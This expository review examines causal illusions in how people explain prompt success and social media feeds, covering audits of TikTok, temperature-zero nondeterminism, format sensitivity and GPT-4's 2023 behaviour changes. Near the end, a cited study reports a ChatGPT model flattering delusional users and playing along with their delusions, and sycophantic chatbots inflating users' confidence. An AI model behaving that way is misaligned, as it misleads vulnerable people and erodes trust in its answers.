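When ΔP is positive or negative, people can usually tell which, and they are sensitive to how strong the relationship is, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. Their judgments go wrong most consistently when there is no relationship. But even a harmful practice can look helpful if success is common enough. *Causal illusions in the classroom*, which is about why teachers come to believe in ineffective methods, cites experiments in which frequent outcomes inflated people's judgments although the true contingency was negative. A phrase that lowered a model's success rate from 80% to 75% would still give the user in the example 60 successes to remember.

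Many experiments exaggerate the illusion because they use a rating scale from 0 (no effect) to 100. People who are unsure can err only upwards on this scale, which raises the average. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* compared it with a scale that also allowed negative answers. The illusion was smaller on the second scale but did not disappear.

Experience does not seem to protect people from causal illusions. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, gave one group 48 trials of a medicine-style task and another group 288. The supposed cause and the outcome were both frequent but unrelated, and there was moderate evidence that the extra trials made no difference. Spacing out the trials does not seem to help either. *Causal illusions in the classroom* reports that frequent outcomes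 misled people even when they saw one trial a day for 24 days. A prompt writer with years of practice may know a great deal, but more uncontrolled trials add little information if they are all biased in the same way.

Some people are also more susceptible to causal illusions than others. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* notes that people who develop stronger illusions in the laboratory are more likely to hold superstitious, paranormal or pseudoscientific beliefs.

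Changing how people collect evidence works better than giving them more of it. Matute's instruction to act only half the time gave people a baseline for what happened when they did nothing. A prompt writer could get a similar baseline by tossing a coin to decide whether to add a phrase. Teaching the scientific method also helps, but only partly, as the title of *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* indicates.

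*Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* found that people gave the medicine more credit for recoveries when they had learned to expect few of them than when they had learned to expect many. Similarly, a user who switches to a better model but still expects the old model's failure rate may credit their favorite phrase with successes that the new model would have had anyway. Running a few prompts without the phrase first would give them a better idea of what to expect.

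### Do people who use models run the missing trials?

Participants in these experiments usually cannot see what would have happened to the same patient without the medicine. People who use language models can come close by sending the same request again without the phrase they are testing, and few technologies make such a comparison so easy.

The available evidence suggests that ordinary users seldom do this. O'Brien and colleagues found few repeated prompts in a sample of chat logs, and most of the red-teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organized record of what they had tried. Seymour and colleagues' participants felt that rewording a question would change the answer, but many thought that asking the same question later would produce the same answer, provided Copilot's sources had not changed. This belief makes rerunning a prompt seem pointless, and it implies that any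 difference between two answers must come from the wording.

These participants developed their prompting strategies mainly by trial and error, with help from friends and social media. The strategies often contradicted one another. Some people wrote as much detail as they could because they thought it produced more detailed answers, while others kept their prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. These strategies can't all be right for the same task, although each might suit some tasks. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants often blamed their own prompts. All 20 were students new to Copilot, so professional red-teamers may be more careful.

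No published experiment appears to have tested the illusion of causality with a chatbot in place of the medicine. One would be easy to run, with replies that succeeded 75% of the time whatever the participant typed. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) instead tested language models for the illusion, asking them to judge, among other things, how likely bad luck was after someone broke a mirror.

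The closest evidence comes from image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts for one of three versions of OpenAI's DALL-E. They analyzed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 people. The same prompt can produce better or worse pictures by chance, so the researchers ran each prompt ten more times to see how good its pictures usually were and whether the participant had been lucky or unlucky.

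After a lucky picture, people stayed closer to their previous prompt than they did after an unlucky one, and they were more likely to keep the whole prompt and add to it. This looks a lot like Skinner's account of the pigeons, in which a chance reward strengthens whatever the bird was doing. Sticking with the prompt doesn't seem to have harmed these users, because their next attempt tended to be better after a lucky picture. That advantage did not appear in every analysis, and a lucky first picture had no reliable effect on how well people did overall. Jahani and colleagues recorded what people typed but not why, so the results don't show that anyone formed a false belief about a particular word.

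Participants could have checked whether a result was luck by sending the same prompt again. But the researchers excluded anyone who did so five or more times in a row, because they took this as a sign of low effort. The rule was reasonable for a contest to match a picture, though it would also exclude someone carefully measuring the noise.

In the same experiment, people who used DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people who used DALL-E 2. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the improvement. The other half came from the way DALL-E 3 users had adapted their prompts. Trial and error can therefore lead people to prompts that really are better, even when the feedback is noisy. But people can find a better prompt without knowing which changes improved it, and the laboratory studies suggest that they will often have an explanation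 anyway.

Users can also miss a real cause and credit their prompts instead. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 machine learning novices two chatbots to help them fix faulty programs, one that tended to agree with users' mistaken ideas and one that tended to correct them. The researchers didn't tell participants how the two differed. Participants did worse with the agreeable chatbot, but 17 of the 24 (71%) did not mention any difference related to its agreeableness. Many attributed the differences they did notice to their own prompting, the one thing they knew they had changed. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they had not asked open-ended questions. Participants spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and some might have worked out the real cause with more time.

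An agreeable chatbot can also make people more confident in a wrong theory. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI system. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but no closer to finding the rule. A user who asks a chatbot whether a favorite phrase in a prompt is helping may likewise grow more confident without finding out, and would learn more by sending the prompt again without the phrase.

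## Folk theories of social media feeds compared with audits

Folk theories of social media feeds are the closest precedent for folk theories of language models. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook or TikTok selects for each user. Companies keep the selection rules mostly secret and change them often. Researchers have been collecting people's explanations of feeds for more than a decade. They have also begun to audit feeds by setting up accounts that behave in a fixed way and recording what the platform shows them. An audit can check some of the beliefs that people describe in interviews.

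### Friends who seemed to have gone quiet

A decade ago, many Facebook users did not know that their feed left anything out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly represent the US population. They asked whether a public post by a hypothetical friend would appear in the person's feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) were sure it would, because they thought Facebook showed them everything their friends posted. If they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or not visited often enough.

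The researchers then showed participants a tool that displayed all their friends' recent posts beside the ones Facebook had selected. Eleven of the 25 discovered that they had been wrong about why some friends never appeared in their feed. Seven had assumed that these friends did not post, a few thought the friends had left Facebook, and some had concluded that the friendship was not very close. These participants had correctly noticed that the friends were missing, but attributed this to the friends' behavior because they did not know Facebook filtered the feed.

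The other 15 participants knew that Facebook filtered their feeds, and most had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends far more than others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. A few had looked at friends' own pages and found posts that had never appeared in their feeds. Those missing posts are good evidence of a filter, and anyone with an account could have checked for them.

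How long someone had been on Facebook made no noticeable difference to whether they knew about the filter, but what they did there seemed to matter more. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, and Facebook shows such managers how many people each post reaches. All 15 participants who knew about the filter had also used settings to adjust their feed. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn about an algorithm by actively engaging with it, though people who already suspected a filter may have been more likely to look for the settings.

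### Ten theories of one feed

People can know that a filter exists without knowing how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), a follow-up by Eslami and colleagues, describes ten folk theories from 40 Facebook users. These were probably the same 40 people as in the first paper, because the researchers had said there that they would report participants' theories later.

Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten folk theories. Some participants thought that they saw more of the people they interacted with most, of new friends, or of people who belonged to the same groups. Others thought that popular posts spread further, that plain text reached more people than photos or video, or that an original photo did better than a shared one. Some believed that friends who posted constantly crowded out the rest, or that hiding a type of post kept similar ones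 away. One person guessed that Facebook picked about 20% of a friend's posts at random. The vaguest theory was that Facebook was all-seeing and could infer traits such as a user's politics.

Facebook was using close to 100,000 factors to choose posts at the time, according to a source that Eslami and colleagues cite. With that many, a theory that names one could easily be true and still explain very little about a particular feed. The interviews can't show which factors mattered most, or whether Facebook used a given one.

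Participants saw their feeds through an interface with "seams", the researchers' term for visible hints about what the algorithm was doing. These hints helped them develop theories quickly. But when the researchers asked how they would control their feeds, participants used only two of the ten theories, one about interacting with people and one about hiding posts. Eight of the 40 could not think of any way to control their feeds. Participants may have chosen those two theories because both suggest something a user can do, and the choice is not evidence that they were the most accurate.

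Hints can also unsettle people who already have a theory. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested a program that estimated how positive a piece of writing was by adding up scores for individual words. In one version, the program highlighted each word to show how it had affected the result. The highlighting helped people who had no idea how the program worked, but people who already had a theory tended to fixate on the flaws it revealed and lost confidence in the program. The program was simple and did make mistakes, so some loss of confidence was reasonable.

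### How people form and revise their theories

People base most of their theories about feeds on what they see in them. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 28 people aged 19 to 25 about how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decided who saw their posts. It found that 89% drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with outside sources such as friends and news articles.

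Their reasoning varied in quality. One participant saw a button for hiding similar content and inferred that content must be a key factor in the feed. But a company can offer a button without giving it much weight. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the idea that Instagram took location into account, because her American friends' posts did not get priority while she was in the United States. Her reasoning was better because she had looked for a case that could prove the idea wrong. Even so, she may have interacted more with her friends in Singapore, which could have hidden a smaller effect of location.

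Some participants looked for confirmation before they relied on a theory. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected her Facebook feed, and became sure when her boyfriend told her so. He had got the idea from a Reddit post. If the post's author had also been guessing from an ordinary feed, the agreement added little evidence.

The researchers also gave participants cards naming factors they had not mentioned and asked them to revise their account of the feed. Partly on this basis, the researchers judged that 17 of the 28 held their theories flexibly and eight held them rigidly, and they could not classify the other three. The people with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observation of the platform, with little input from others. One of them rejected every new card. Since the researchers had no accurate model of the platforms, they could not tell whether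 the rigid theories were wrong.

In the later study of how people cope with changing platforms, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks. All of them noticed changes, but they often misidentified what had changed. When asked for examples of changes to an algorithm, they gave visible changes to features almost half the time. One participant, who was getting fewer reactions than five years earlier, wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" The participant had no way to tell which explanation was right.

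People revised their theories differently depending on how detailed the theories were. Those who knew only that some system was at work, or that it affected what they saw, mostly watched and waited, then made small adjustments to what they posted. One of them allowed about an hour to explore each update. People who thought they knew the specific factors looked for more information and ran more tests.

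In the most ambitious test, one participant recruited nine friends to find out whether Facebook's reaction buttons had different effects. Three of the ten used only "like" on an agreed set of friends, pages and groups, three used only "love", three reacted as they normally would, and one did not react at all. They counted how often posts from the agreed sources appeared and concluded that "love" brought more of them.

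This was much better than guessing, because the participants compared several behaviors at the same time and included someone who did nothing. But the ten people had different histories on Facebook, and with only three in a group, one unusual feed could have produced the result. A proper comparison would have needed accounts with the same history.

### What happened when accounts pressed "Not Interested"

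One of the most common complaints about feeds is that they keep showing things users have asked not to see. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or PTSD, most of whom used Instagram, YouTube or TikTok daily. Almost all of them said the buttons for showing disinterest did not work. One had blocked the same source "like seven times" and still saw it.

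Milton and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for this inability to connect one's actions with changes in the feed and with their emotional effects. Participants couldn't tell which of several buttons would remove a topic, or whether a button had done anything. Some reported that their feeds had suddenly reverted to generic content for no apparent reason. Participants thought that platforms counted any attention as approval, so that an angry comment or a video watched in horror would bring more of the same. Many believed that companies did this deliberately to keep people scrolling. Neither the workshops nor an audit of the feed could establish that motive.

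Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button. They cloned accounts so that they could compare accounts with the same viewing history. TikTok's app sends the company's servers a record of what each user watches. The researchers captured these records from one account, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

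The main experiment covered three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), with five runs for each. Every run had three phases, and each account went through 200 videos per phase:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A comparison account skipped everything.
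2. The researchers made four clones of the account that had shown an interest. Two skipped all videos, including those on the topic. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
3. One account from each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching videos on the topic.

A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified each video as on or off topic using the video's description, hashtags and similar information. Its classifications matched those of most human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, although it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

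TikTok's recommendations quickly matched the accounts' interests. In the first phase, 89 of the 200 videos shown to the account interested in cooking were about cooking, compared with 17 for the account that skipped everything. For sports betting the figures were 89 and three, and for fitness they were 76 and three.

To measure how well the "Not Interested" button worked, the researchers ran a separate test with pairs of cloned accounts, using cooking videos. These videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. In the main experiment, the button worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs.

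The topic often came back in the third phase. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin account, which had not resumed.

| Topic | "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
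| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
| All topics | 10 of 15 runs | 11 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

### How much of the complaint survives

The claim that the button does nothing was false for these accounts. Pressing it cut their share of cooking videos by 84% compared with accounts that kept watching, even though they had watched each video before rejecting it. This result also counts against the strongest version of the belief that platforms treat all attention as approval.

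A weaker version of the complaint still holds, that the button does not get rid of a topic for good. In a third of the runs, the topic returned when the account started watching it again, even after the account had consistently rejected it for up to 200 videos. Many people would want a feed to respond when their interests change, but someone trying to avoid betting videos may watch one in a weak moment and not want more. One participant in Milton and colleagues' workshops wanted to throw unwanted content out and "never have it come back".

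To test relapse, the researchers compared accounts that resumed watching the topic with accounts that kept rejecting it, but they did not include a new account that started watching it for the first time. The results therefore show that watching can override earlier rejections, but not that TikTok had remembered the original interest.

A user could press a button that works and decide that it doesn't, which is the reverse of the illusion of causality. At 4.75%, about ten of the next 200 videos would still be about cooking, compared with about 61 without the button. Each of the ten looks like a failure, and the user can't notice the 51 or so that were removed because they never see the feed without the button.

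Real users also behave differently from the test accounts, which rejected every video on a single topic. A person might press the button twice, give up and go on watching other things. On TikTok the button is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press on the video, so some people may never find it. The workshop participants used several platforms and worried about distressing posts on mental health, which the audit did not cover. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't undermine the experience of people who saw no effect, because a statistically significant change can still fall short of what a user expected.

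### Other beliefs about what moves a feed

An earlier audit, *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022), compared the effects of different actions. In the summer of 2021, the researchers ran pairs of automated accounts on TikTok's website. One account in each pair performed an action, such as liking certain posts, while the other scrolled through the same number of posts and spent the same time on each. They needed the second account because even identical accounts get somewhat different feeds. They repeated most comparisons about 20 times.

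Boeker and Urman found that following a creator influenced the TikTok feed most, then liking a post, then watching it for longer. Language and location mattered too. People are therefore right when they say that the feed responds to what they do, or that it uses watching time. TikTok's documentation, as quoted by Kaplan and colleagues, says the best way to curate the feed "is to simply use and enjoy the app", which might not lead a user to expect that watching matters less than following or liking. Boeker and Urman warn that TikTok changes its algorithm periodically, so their ranking may have been accurate only for a short time.

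Boeker and Urman describe a study by Klug and colleagues that identified three common theories among TikTok video makers about how to reach an audience: that engagement helps a video, that the time of posting matters, and that using many hashtags helps. Klug and colleagues analyzed data on videos and found support for the first two but not the third. Three theories are too few to give a general success rate. Engagement is also hard to interpret as a cause, because a video that TikTok recommends widely will collect more likes and comments as a result.

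### Controls that do nothing

People can also be pleased with a control that doesn't work. *The illusion of control* (2018) studied people who were given settings that had no effect on their social media feeds. Springer and Whittaker report that these placebo controls made people more satisfied with their feeds. They also cite experiments in which people rated a system's entirely random output as moderately accurate.

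*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller placebo effect than the original study did, so the effect may be weaker than it first seemed. Kristen Vaccaro worked on both studies. Even a small effect means a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that a setting works.

The Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' first study may have experienced something similar. Thirty of the 40 answered a follow-up two to six months later, and 21 of them said they had started trying to influence what Facebook showed them, for example by being choosier about what they liked. Participants generally felt more in control than before. Some of these methods probably worked, but nobody measured whether the feeds had changed as people intended.

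### The defense of practical knowledge

Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge folk theories mainly by whether they are correct. On this view, they are practical knowledge that people need to get things done on a platform that doesn't disclose how it works. Someone whose income or safety depends on who sees a post can't wait for an audit. DeVito borrows the idea that people have to "play the visibility game" from Cotter, who studied influencers on Instagram.

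DeVito and colleagues call a folk theory "good enough" if it helps people achieve their goals. Their example is a student from India who wanted friends at home to see photos of life in America. At first the photos got little attention. Then the student noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post, and began using them. The photos got more attention, including from the people the student wanted to reach.

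There are good reasons to accept the defense. Users have sometimes been right before anyone told them, as when some worked out that Facebook filtered their feeds. They also notice effects that matter to them and that an audit of cooking videos would miss. And platforms have an interest in how people see their products, so a company's account of its own feed does not automatically deserve more trust than a careful user's.

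But the student's theory was useful only if hashtags brought the extra attention, and that is also a causal claim. The photos might have improved, or the student might have gained followers over the same period. Adding hashtags to a random selection of posts would have tested this. If those posts did better, that would justify using hashtags, but it wouldn't show that they were the main factor. Usefulness is therefore a good defense of tested claims about what an intervention does, and a much weaker defense of explanations that only accompanied a success.

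The hashtag theory would do little harm if it were wrong, but other mistaken theories do more. Eslami and colleagues cite research on people who blocked new mothers because they thought the women posted too many baby pictures. These users' feeds showed the pictures often because they were popular with other users. Blocking would have removed the pictures, so the theory was useful in the narrow sense, but people blocked their friends for something the platform had done.

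### Why a prompt is easier to test than a feed

Someone who uses a feed can't go back and press a different button to see what would have changed. What the platform shows next depends on everything the person has done there and on what other people have posted since. Kaplan and colleagues could compare two outcomes from the same user history only because they had worked out how TikTok's app communicates with its servers and learned to imitate it.

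Even looking at a feed can change it. If the researchers had measured an account's interests by skipping through 200 videos, they would have seen fewer videos on the topic as they went, and if they had watched the videos, they would have seen more. To check their clones, they found a way to request the next 200 videos without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them, which ordinary users can't do.

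A chatbot normally starts each conversation afresh, so a user can send the same prompt in 20 separate conversations, then in another 20 with one phrase removed. One person can run this comparison in an afternoon, and it is fairer than the test of Facebook's reactions, in which the participant needed nine friends and could not give them the same history.

One advantage of studying feeds is that the results are easier to score. The four people who checked Kaplan and colleagues' classifications agreed almost perfectly on whether a video was about cooking, fitness or betting. People would probably agree less often on which of two essays is better, so a prompt writer has to choose a scoring rule first.

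Chatbots that keep notes about their users are more like feeds, because notes from earlier attempts may affect later ones. It is therefore better to turn the notes off before testing a phrase.

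## Why the same prompt can behave differently: randomness, hidden changes and small samples

Two answers to the same prompt can differ, and it is hard to know why. If a user adds a phrase to a prompt and the answer improves, the phrase may have helped, but the improvement could also come from a confound, meaning another factor that varied along with the phrase. The software may have picked different tokens by chance, any other rewording might have worked as well, the company may have updated the model since the last attempt, or the message may have gone to a different model. Researchers have measured several of these confounds, and some are large enough to hide the effect of a phrase.

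### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so random picks can't explain why the same prompt still gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains the main reason.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds up a vast number of values for every token, and the order depends on how busy the server is:

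1. The server processes requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, because this makes better use of the chip.
3. A different split means a different order of addition, so rounding produces slightly different totals.
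4. Those totals feed into the score of each candidate token. When two candidates are almost tied for first place, a tiny difference can change which one comes out on top, and the rest of the answer may then take another course.

To measure this effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the kernels with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. Claims about what causes a model's behavior need this kind of ablation, which removes the suspected cause and checks whether the effect disappears.

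The fix slows the model down. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix.

Rounding matters only when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly affects token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, but has almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the changed tokens to near-ties between the top two scores. A short factual answer may therefore never vary, while a long essay contains many near-ties where rounding could change the next token.

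Many of the resulting differences are harmless, such as naming Queens in one run and New York City in another. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same wording, with the software always taking the most likely token, and found that one run was right and the other wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites higher measurements by Atil and colleagues, in which accuracy on the same set of tasks moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the model and the task.

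Server load changes the output through this mechanism, but nothing in the lab's analysis suggests that a larger batch makes the model more likely to pick the worse of two tokens. The mechanism could still easily lead to a new folk theory that models get worse at busy times.

### The explanation engineers used to give

Before this analysis, many engineers had a different explanation. The chips that run language models do many calculations at once, in parallel threads. Engineers thought the chip added numbers in whatever order the threads finished, and that rounding made the result depend on that order. Willison (2025) wrote in a note on the lab's article that he, like many others, had believed this.

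The account was right about rounding but wrong about what changes the order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one of these chips and got identical results every time, even though the chip was using many threads and rounding. Some operations depend on which thread finishes first, but language models usually generate text without them. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would produce the same answers. An individual user sees variation because other people's requests keep changing.

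The engineers' account was a folk theory by the definition used here. Technical people had picked it up from one another, it sounded plausible, and it correctly predicted that answers would vary at temperature zero. But the batch explanation predicts the same thing, so seeing answers vary could not show which was right. To tell them apart, someone had to run the arithmetic on its own and then change the kernels.

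The mistake also had practical consequences, because someone who believes that parallel chips are unavoidably random has no reason to look for a fix. Others try to get repeatable answers by setting a seed, a number that makes the software repeat the same random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens. It doesn't affect the arithmetic or which requests share a batch.

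### What a change of wording or format does

Testing a phrase also changes the prompt's wording, and models can respond to changes that mean nothing to a person. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the format of prompts for 53 tasks. A change might be a label in capitals, a different separator in place of a colon, or options numbered with Roman numerals instead of letters. For each task they tried ten randomly chosen formats and recorded the accuracy gap between the best and worst.

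The median gap between formats across models and tasks was 7.5 percentage points, well below the often-quoted maximum of 76, which came from LLaMA-2-13B. In a separate search over 320 formats with GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Formats that worked well on one model didn't reliably work well on another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another about 14% of the time.

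Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. They first scored the answers by the rigid methods common in earlier research, which can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. They then scored them again with a language model that checked whether the meaning was right. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

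This suggests that average accuracy was much steadier than researchers had thought. But a user asks one question at a time, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of answers by hand. Only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and the figure was 52% on a set of very hard science questions.

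*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 outputs from four models, supports the point about scoring. It reports that much of the difference in accuracy came from whether a program could extract the answer from the reply. A person reading a chat window can ignore an odd layout, but a developer whose software reads the replies will see it as a failure. The argument isn't settled, however, because *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

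A comparison of rewording a prompt with repeating it is more useful for judging folk theories. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* gave four models questions in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. For a small Qwen model, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time within one wording and 17.2% of the time across wordings. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the answers right, which left little room for disagreement.

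These were mostly small or older models, and today's best ones may be steadier. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which format affected GPT-4 less but still affected it, and no format was best in every case.

People who believe that wording matters are therefore right in general, but they may be wrong about a particular phrase. If almost any rewording can turn a wrong answer into a right one, a promise of a tip might help only because it changed the prompt. A fair test would compare the original prompt, the prompt with the tip, and several versions with an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. *The Wording Effect* (2026) takes a similar approach to benchmarks, reporting the worst and best scores across equivalent wordings alongside the usual score.

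### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the spring and summer of 2023, many heavy users became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI still offered to developers. In one test in the revised edition, the researchers asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime; half were and half were not. They asked each question with and without an instruction to think step by step.

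| Version | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

With the instruction to "think step by step", GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. The June version gave only an answer, almost always that the number was composite, without any reasoning. GPT-3.5 tended in March to answer "No" and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion, but in June it reasoned first. The belief that the instruction helps would therefore have been right for GPT-4 only in March and for GPT-3.5 only in June.

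Ordinary variation can't explain a drop of 33 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that, in the same study, a single model version gave a different answer in only 2.8% or 7.0% of cases when the researchers asked again.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the paper's first version in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished between a model's capabilities and its behavior. Capabilities come mostly from expensive pretraining, while developers regularly adjust behavior with cheaper training afterwards. So a prompt can stop working even though the model could still do the task if asked differently.

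Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the first edition had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task. The March version would list a number's possible factors and then answer that it was prime without dividing by any of them.

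The revised edition's balanced set of numbers doesn't settle this objection, even though the March version still scored 84% on it. The two teams chose different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A rule that called numbers composite if they were even or ended in 5, and called all others prime, would score about 84% on the revised test without any further checking. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but it makes the score weak evidence of a skill that the model later lost.

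The first edition's programming test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues counted code as a failure if it did not run exactly as the model wrote it, so a newer version of the model that added explanatory text around the code scored worse. They did not check whether the code itself was correct.

Users were therefore right that behavior had changed, at least on some prompts. The study did not establish that GPT-4 had become less capable, and it offered no evidence for the popular explanation that OpenAI had degraded the model to save money. OpenAI denied doing so, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his coauthors weren't suggesting it had. Willison (2023), a skeptic quoted in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more flaws, though this explanation was also untested.

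Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. People work hard to find prompts that suit their tasks, and those prompts may stop working even if the model can still do the task. Software built on a model may also break when the format of its replies changes.

### What a model's name guarantees

Developers who want a stable model can now ask for a fixed version, but companies make different promises about what stays the same.

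| Company | Names for fixed versions | Names that move to newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The weights and configuration stay the same for each model ID | Short names for some models before the 4.6 generation |
| OpenAI | Snapshots are meant to keep performance and behavior consistent | "chat-latest", which follows the model in ChatGPT |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | "Latest" names, with two weeks' notice by email |

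Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that the systems around a model can change even when the weights do not, including the software that routes requests, the classifiers that check for unsafe content, and the code that picks tokens. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor. It tells developers that if a previously stable model behaves oddly, an update to these systems is the most likely cause. That is a useful default explanation, but it is still a guess in any particular case.

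A model's behavior can change under the same name, although OpenAI tells developers on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that snapshots let them lock in a version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised developers to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had concluded before the fix that the models were bad with images would have been right at the time, but would have needed to test them again afterward.

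A model's behavior can change greatly when a provider updates the model behind an existing name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, the GPT-5 model that OpenAI offered to developers as "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery or playing along with a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as disagreeing. In October, the model under the same name showed roughly ten times as much helpful behavior as harmful. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from an earlier project, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

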